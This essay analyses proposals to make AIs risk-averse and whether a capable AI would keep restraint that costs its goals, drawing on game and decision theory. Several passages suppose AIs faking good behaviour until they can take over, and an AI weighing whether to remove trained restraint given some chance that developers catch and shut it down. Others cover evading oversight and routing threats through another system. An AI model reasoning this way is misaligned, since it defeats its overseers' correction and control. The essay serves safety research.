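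How much this answer helps depends on why alignment failed. If trainers couldn't judge the AI's work and rewarded the wrong things, they could still have rewarded risk aversion accurately. But if the AI understood its training and faked good behavior, it could fake risk aversion too, by turning down small gambles until it got a real chance to take over. Forethought accepts that an AI with large ambitions that is already faking would defeat the training, but argues that an AI may learn a simple trait before it understands enough to fake anything. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it for the most capable models.

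Alignment could also fail because good behavior learned in ordinary situations doesn't carry over to extraordinary ones, in which case risk aversion might well fail in the same way. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that risk aversion would carry over if the AI was already severely misaligned. Thornley replied that he wasn't confident it would either, but that the chances were high enough to justify larger experiments. Although the objection doesn't refute the proposal, it shows that developers shouldn't treat risk aversion as an independent safeguard, because some causes of alignment failure would also make risk aversion fail.

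Greenblatt also questioned whether people should want cautious AIs. He argued that an AI that gambles on a takeover will probably fail, and that its attempt would be more convincing evidence of danger than another AI's admission, made for money, of its real goal. A cautious AI might instead wait until it was sure to win. Thornley answered that people could pay risk-averse AIs for both evidence and useful work without risking a successful takeover. Greenblatt still thought failed takeovers would be much better evidence, but said he would, on balance, prefer risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones.

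### Where the content of the goal matters again

Forethought discusses eight possible problems with its proposal. An AI could save up its payments for a rebellion, or learn from them to care more about resources than it otherwise would. The training might also produce a timid character, and the AI might later decide that the attitude it was trained to have is irrational and abandon it. For several of the other problems, the danger depends on what the AI wants.

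A payment works only if the AI can use it to get something it values. Forethought suggests offering money or computing time, which are useful for many goals, or asking the AI what it would like. But an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever builds another AI may not be able to buy even a small part of that with 394 dollars. Thornley thinks such cases are rare, because an AI with almost any goal can secure a small gain now. Even an AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist in the year 3000 could launch some into space. He may be right about most goals, but developers who don't know an AI's goal can't tell whether it is an exception.

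Risk aversion can make a paperclip maker easier to satisfy with a payment, but it can make AIs with some other goals more dangerous. An AI that cared only about human welfare and applied the same formula to it would give up enormous benefits to avoid a tiny chance of a future full of suffering. Forethought warns that such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

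Finally, an AI that avoids fights may also give in to threats. Forethought describes an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to, and that can use each dollar to make a blue one or prevent a red one. With α = 0.01, an outcome of 2,000 red paperclips has a utility of 1 − e^20, or about −485 million, while no outcome is worth more than 1. If B threatens to make 2,000 red paperclips, the AI will pay far more than the average damage to stop it:

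| Chance that B carries out the threat | Most a risk-neutral AI would pay | Most this AI would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | Less than a cent | About 177 dollars |
| 1 in 100 | 20 dollars | About 1,539 dollars |
| Certain | 2,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars |

B doesn't even need a credible commitment, since a very small chance that B will carry out its threat is enough to make the AI give in. The AI will rarely fight B, but others will have a strong reason to threaten the AI.

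Forethought also considers whether outsiders might pay a risk-averse AI to work for them. It replies that the AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars from its developers to a 50 percent chance of the whole universe from anyone else. This reasoning works for offers, because the AI gives more weight to a payment's probability than to its size, but not for threats, where a large enough loss outweighs a very low probability. One critic in the LessWrong discussion considered manipulation by adversaries a substantial problem for the proposal.

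An AI's vulnerability to extortion depends on what it could lose, given its goal. If an AI wants only blue paperclips, doesn't mind red ones and has nothing yet, B would have nothing to threaten. Developers who don't know their AI's goal therefore can't tell whether risk aversion would protect it from harmful conflict or make it a target for extortion.

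## Whether an AI would keep restraint that costs its goal

If training makes an AI so cautious that others can extort resources from it, the AI may have a reason to get rid of the caution. The same is true of any restraint that costs an agent something it wants. Restraint that costs nothing avoids this problem, but a capable agent would presumably adopt it without help. Critics of the add-on can therefore put a dilemma to its supporters:

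1. Restraint either serves the agent's goal or it doesn't.
2. If it does, a capable agent will adopt it unaided, so the add-on is redundant.
3. If it doesn't, the agent has a reason to remove it.
4. A capable agent with a reason to remove a disposition will find a way to do so.
5. So the add-on is either redundant or temporary.

The argument doesn't mention any particular goal, so if it works, it counts against adding restraint to any capable agent.

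The second premise resembles what Allan Dafoe named the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which holds that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. This hypothesis is about ability, so it doesn't imply that an AI will spare a rival it can safely threaten. In an online discussion of s-risks, one commenter argued for the premise more directly. He wrote that a superintelligence won't need people to tell it the best theory of bargaining, because it has every incentive to bargain well and people can't hope to outdo it. The reply was that superintelligences will probably descend from models like GPT-4, and may bargain however their training taught them to without ever reflecting on it.

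The third premise fits the standard view of choice, which some philosophers dispute. On that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent's beliefs and values completely determine what she chooses. This leaves no room for a separate habit of restraint. If A's restraint doesn't follow from what it believes and values, A will see it as interference. Bostrom's argument that agents protect their final goals gives A no reason to keep the restraint, since that argument doesn't cover rules or habits.

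### One threat, worked through

Suppose agents A and B each decide whether to threaten the other. A threat wins 20 units with probability 0.8. Otherwise the threatener carries it out, which costs the threatener 15 units and the target 30. Making a threat is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 15 = 13 units on average, and receiving one costs 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22. If both agents make threats, each expects 13 − 22 = −9. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

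| | B threatens | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens | −9, −9 | 13, −22 |
| A abstains | −22, 13 | 0, 0 |

If A never makes threats, it gets 13 units less than it would by threatening, whatever B does. It gets −22 instead of −9 if B threatens, and 0 instead of 13 if B abstains. If A can prove 3 theorems with each unit, it proves 39 fewer theorems in every dispute because of its restraint, so this disposition falls under the third premise. But if each agent can verify that the other will abstain, and both do, each gets 0 instead of −9. That gain of 9 units falls under the second premise.

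The game involves two different dispositions, so it may not confirm the dilemma as it seems to. One is never to threaten anyone, and the other is not to threaten agents that verifiably won't threaten you. If A is capable, it would want the second, but it can get the 9 units only if B changes too and each can check the other. A may understand that mutual restraint would benefit it and still have no way to show B what it will do.

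The fourth premise also needs a qualification, because removing a disposition can be risky. Suppose that if A tried to remove its restraint, there would be a 10 percent chance that its developers would catch it and shut it down, which A counts as a loss of 1,000 units. Trying then carries an expected loss of 100 units. If removing the restraint gains A 13 units per dispute, trying is worthwhile only if A expects at least eight more disputes. Oversight can therefore keep an unwanted disposition in place, but only until A can evade that oversight, which is when restraint would matter most.

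### Before and after the other side commits

The first premise is that restraint either serves A's goal or doesn't, but whether it does can change from one day to the next. Suppose B will bind itself never to threaten A if it sees tonight that A is restrained. Being restrained tonight improves A's prospects from −9 to 0. Tomorrow, once B is bound, A would get 13 by making a threat and 0 by abstaining.

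Gregory Kavka described a similar problem in "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would get the money before it was time to drink, and you could keep it without drinking. Kavka argued that you probably can't form the intention, because you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink. Likewise, an A that expects to drop its restraint later can't sincerely intend to keep it, and a B that can follow A's reasoning will notice.

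A would therefore benefit from making its restraint impossible to remove. It should be willing to give up as much as 9 units to do so, because B's cooperation is worth that much to it. The dilemma leaves out this reason for a capable agent to protect a disposition that it knows will later set back its goal.

The same reasoning can support aggression. In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), Kavka considered a country that may have good reason to intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack, because the intention may prevent the attack, but no good reason to retaliate once attacked. Similarly, if B refuses to give in to A's threat, A loses 15 units by carrying it out and gains nothing. But if B knew that A would always back down, B would have no reason to give in. A may therefore want to make itself an agent that carries out its threats. Even if capable agents adopt every disposition that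 serves their goals, some of those dispositions won't be peaceful.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational agent would keep its side of the bargain. He compared straightforward maximizers, who take every gain they can get, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate even when cheating would pay. Constrained maximizers can do better because others who recognize this disposition are willing to deal with them. Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is also rational to act on it. If so, A has no reason to drop its restraint after B has bound itself. Derek Parfit and others rejected Gauthier's inference from disposition to action because it can be rational to make yourself into someone who will later act irrationally.

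Decision theorists still disagree about this. In one puzzle, you see two transparent boxes. One always holds 1,000 dollars, and the other holds a million only if a reliable predictor expected you to leave the 1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory partly to recommend taking just the million. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that they judge a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent, and people who take one box usually end up much richer. Schwarz himself thinks it is rational to take both, because once the boxes are in front of you, that is guaranteed to get you 1,000 dollars more. An extremely capable A could reason like Schwarz and threaten B once B is bound, or reason like Gauthier and refrain.

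Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can often but not always tell what they are disposed to do. In the threat game, suppose A abstains whenever B passes a test of restraint. Restrained agents always pass, but so do some impostors. With a restrained B, A gets 0 instead of the −9 it would get if both threatened, a gain of 9. With an impostor, A gets −22 instead of −9, a loss of 13. A therefore gains from conditional restraint on average only if more than 13/22 (about 59 percent) of the agents that pass are really restrained.

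### Building an agent that wants something else

An agent can also bind itself by giving the decision to someone with different preferences, as in Schelling's example of putting sadists in charge of punishment. Economists call this strategic delegation. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analyzed it in "Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly" (1987). In their model, the owners of competing firms care only about profit but can publicly reward their managers for sales as well.

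In a simple version of Fershtman and Judd's model, two firms choose how much to produce. The price starts 100 dollars above the cost of a unit and falls by a dollar for each unit sold. If both managers care only about profit, each firm makes about 33 units and earns about 1,111 dollars. If one owner also rewards sales, that manager can credibly commit to producing more. The firm makes 50 units, its rival cuts back to 25, and the owner earns 1,250 dollars. But if both owners do this, each firm makes 40 units and earns only 800 dollars. When firms choose prices instead of quantities, Fershtman and Judd found that owners want managers who compete less fiercely than a profit-seeker would, and both firms gain. The same final goal, profit, leads an owner to want an aggressive manager in one market and a restrained one in the other.

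An AI designing a successor is in a similar position to these owners. If A wants only theorems, it might still build a successor that intrinsically dislikes making threats. In the threat game, if the successor never threatened anyone, B would threaten it and A would get −22. But if it spared only agents like itself, B would have a reason to build one too, and both sides would go from −9 to 0. A would then have no reason to remove the dislike, even though it isn't part of A's own goal.

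This works only if B can see what A has built. If a firm's owner rewarded sales in secret, the rival wouldn't cut its output, and the owner would lose money by distorting the manager's incentives. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a more general result of this kind in "Evolution of Preferences" (2007). In their model, selection rather than an owner shapes preferences. Individuals meet in random pairs to play a game, each acting on its own preferences. A separate material payoff, which may be unrelated to those preferences, determines which types spread.

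If individuals can observe one another's preferences, only efficient outcomes are stable. In the threat game, that means both players abstain from threats. If they can't observe preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action. The threat game's only Nash equilibrium is for both to threaten. So whether selection preserves restraint depends on whether others can recognize it, even if the material stakes are identical.

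Restraint can spread even if agents have only a small chance of recognizing it in each other. Suppose a new type of agent threatens everybody except those it recognizes as its own kind, and recognizes them with probability *p*. Each time it abstains, it gives up 13 units and saves its partner 22. When two agents of this type meet, each therefore gains 22*p* − 13*p* = 9*p* on average compared with always threatening. They do as well as any other agent against everyone else, so the type can spread even if *p* is tiny. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya likewise found that some inefficient outcomes that are stable when nobody can observe preferences become unstable when there is a slight chance of observing them. The calculation assumes that threateners can't pass themselves off as the new type. If they learn to, restraint becomes a disadvantage again.

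A comment exchange under *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game* concerns the same condition, whether other agents can observe a commitment. One participant doubts that selection favors commitments that look good in advance if other agents don't observe them before making their own. Another answers that even an agent that considers only the effects of its choices would commit beforehand to some acts that set back its goals. That is right when others will detect the commitment and respond to it. In a dispute where nobody checks for the commitment, restraint sets back A's goal without bringing A any benefit.

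Developers might therefore do more for restraint by making AIs easier to inspect than by training them to be restrained. But easier inspection would also make aggressive commitments more credible. An A that could prove it would always carry out its threats might win more than 80 percent of the time.

### Closing off an option too early

An agent could rule out restraint before learning that restraint would serve its goal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni accepts much of the second premise, since he expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default. But he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. AIs or their overseers could hastily lock in incompatible commitments, a danger he calls "lock-out", and it isn't clear that ordinary progress in AI will produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

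The threat game shows how a minor convenience could lead to this mistake. Suppose A can bind itself today to make threats in every dispute, which would save it 1 unit of planning effort. There is a 50 percent chance that a reliable way to verify restraint will be available by the time it next meets B. If A has bound itself, both will threaten and A will get −9 whether or not verification is available. If A has waited, it will get 0 with verification and −9 without it, or −4.5 on average. Binding itself therefore saves A 1 unit but lowers its expected payoff by 4.5. If A has never thought of verification, it will take only the saving into account.

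Greater intelligence would prevent the mistake only if it came before the commitment. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. The successors may be far wiser than the AIs that built them, but they still inherit demands that add up to 120 percent. Each AI could have promised to withdraw its demand if the other made the same one, but a rival that knew about the promise could exploit it by demanding 60 percent and waiting.

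Teaching AIs to put off every commitment isn't a safe remedy. DiGiovanni points out that SPIs may be harder to arrange if one side moves first, so an agent could also lose the option by committing too late. He warns that measures against lock-out could have large and harmful side effects. He therefore prefers to look for narrow, unambiguous failures rather than try to change how models bargain in general.

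There is little evidence yet about how common such failures are. DiGiovanni reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. He plans to test whether they endorse irreversible commitments without considering more robust alternatives, or fail to look for relevant information when they have the time and tools. He also expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and says it is unclear how much we can learn about later models from current ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief first report on models' willingness to make irreversible commitments, but adds that very few people work on the agenda as a whole.

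The lock-out argument is a good answer to the second premise. An agent that would benefit from restraint may still fail to adopt it, so help from developers can be useful. But that help consists of time, information and a warning against hasty commitments, and it works only if restraint already serves the agent's goals. If B can't threaten back, A will still choose the 13 units, even if it has kept its options open.

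Lock-in might also help developers with the fourth premise. If an AI can bind its successors to a demand, perhaps developers can bind an early AI to restraint before it is able to resist. The binding would have to be very thorough, because a capable A whose goal is hindered by a rule against threats has a strong reason to look for something the rule doesn't cover, such as letting another system make the threat.

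### Attitudes that don't correct themselves

Two equally capable agents could have the same goal, understand all their options and still disagree about whether restraint serves that goal. Suppose two such agents, A and B, had similar training and make the same choice 90 percent of the time. They choose separately, without seeing each other's choice.

One version of A follows evidential decision theory, so it treats its own choice as evidence about B's. If it abstains, B probably abstains too, and A expects 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 22 = −2.2 units. If it threatens, B probably does the same, and A expects −0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 13 = −6.8. It therefore abstains. Another version follows causal decision theory and considers only what its choice brings about. Nothing it does will change B's choice, and a threat is worth 13 more units either way, so it threatens. (The evidential version would also threaten if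 the two agents made the same choice less than about 80 percent of the time.)

This example comes closer than any earlier one to a modular disposition. The two versions of A have the same final goal and the same information about B, and their attitudes would still differ if both wanted paperclips instead of theorems. Either version would also find it difficult to argue itself out of its attitude. Citing Cooper and colleagues, DiGiovanni writes that attitudes about decision theory "aren't self-correcting", and asks how the attitudes of earlier AIs and people might affect later AIs' incentives to use SPIs.

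The game suggests that they might not correct themselves, partly because they would judge any change by the reasoning they already use. If the causal A considers adopting evidential reasoning for its next dispute with B, it decides against it because it expects to lose 13 units. Its switch won't affect a B that already exists and can't see the change. If the evidential A considers adopting causal reasoning, it also decides against it, because it takes its own switch as a sign that B is switching too, which would probably leave both with −9 instead of 0.

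Reflection may still change an agent somewhat. Oesterheld (2019) notes that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend that an agent modify itself to follow a slightly different theory. For example, if A follows causal decision theory, it would gain by becoming an agent that keeps its agreements with anyone who inspects it from now on, because the modification would cause the inspectors to trust it. But it still wouldn't abstain merely because B resembles it, if the causes of that resemblance predate the modification. How much reflection changes an agent therefore depends partly on the decision theory it started with.

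A neutral test of which attitude works best would help, but is hard to find. Clifton and a coauthor argue that telling agents to use whatever procedures "perform well" gives them little guidance. The causal A could be said to perform better because it gets 13 units more than it would have got by abstaining against the same B. But the evidential A could also be said to perform better, because agents like it usually end up with 0, while agents like the causal A usually end up with −9.

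If attitudes like these persist, developers could influence how later AIs bargain by influencing the attitudes of early ones, even if they had failed to control the AIs' final goals. This answers the dilemma better than lock-out does, since the disposition could last in an agent that was free to remove it. But an attitude that led to conflict would be equally persistent, and developers would still need a way to train the one they want. The restraint would also be selective, since both versions of A will threaten B if B's choices have nothing to do with A's.

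### What an agent has no reason to give up

An agent might examine a disposition carefully and find nothing wrong with it by the agent's own standards. Forethought argues this about its formula for risk aversion, which sets a fixed ceiling on the value of any amount of wealth. It concedes that the formula leads to choices that look unwise, but argues that such preferences lack the defects that would usually push a reflective agent to abandon them.

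One such defect is vulnerability to a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although together they leave it worse off. Another is vulnerability to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. An agent that follows the formula maximizes expected utility, so the usual money pumps don't work on it, and neither do the usual Dutch books if its probabilities are coherent.

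A less obvious defect appears when an agent faces the same gamble many times. Suppose the square-root A starts with nothing and can have either 40 dollars for certain or a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars. If it gets this offer once, it takes the 40 dollars, because they are worth √40, or about 6.3, to it and the gamble is worth only 5. Over 100 such offers, always taking the certain money brings 4,000 dollars, worth about 63, while always gambling brings about 5,000 dollars, worth about 71 on average. An A that realizes it will get many such offers therefore has a reason to abandon its caution and gamble.

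Under Forethought's formula, with α = 0.01, the agent prefers the certain 40 dollars to the gamble however many times it faces the choice. In one round, the certain money leaves it 0.670 short of the highest possible utility, and the gamble leaves it 0.684 short on average. When the payoffs from independent choices add up, these shortfalls multiply, so after ten rounds they are about 0.018 for the certain money and 0.022 for the gambles. The same holds if many copies of the AI each face the choice once and consider what they should all do.

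Other kinds of caution may be less durable. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a decision theory self-recommending if an agent using it to choose a decision theory is permitted to choose that same theory. He shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test. Forethought's proposal stays within expected utility theory, so developers who want caution to last have some reason to prefer it to a special rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Real AIs could only approximate the proposal's formula, and Forethought accepts that this might leave them open to some of the problems the exact formula avoids. It attributes this to limited computing power, which an AI can't fix by changing its preferences.

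But this shows only that the agent has no internal reason to change. Spite can satisfy the same axioms, so a consistently spiteful agent would be just as stable. The argument also applies to caution only if caution is part of what the agent wants. If a paperclip maker that values every dollar equally followed Forethought's formula as a separate rule, it would make fewer paperclips on average, so it would have a reason to delete the rule. This doesn't undermine Forethought's proposal, which expects training to change the goal itself, but it does mean that risk aversion survives reflection because it is part of the goal rather than a modular add-on.

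An agent may also lose its reasons for keeping its restraint as it modifies itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies "tiling", the persistence of an agent's properties through such changes. Any property that an argument for persistence relies on must also persist, or the argument fails. Demski therefore typically wants to know whether a whole abstract description of an agent's design will tile, rather than just one feature. Suppose A spares B because A expects B to inspect it, and A then builds a successor that is better at hiding its intentions. The successor may have the same final goal and the same rule about inspected agreements, but it doesn't expect B to catch it cheating, so it has little reason to keep the rule.
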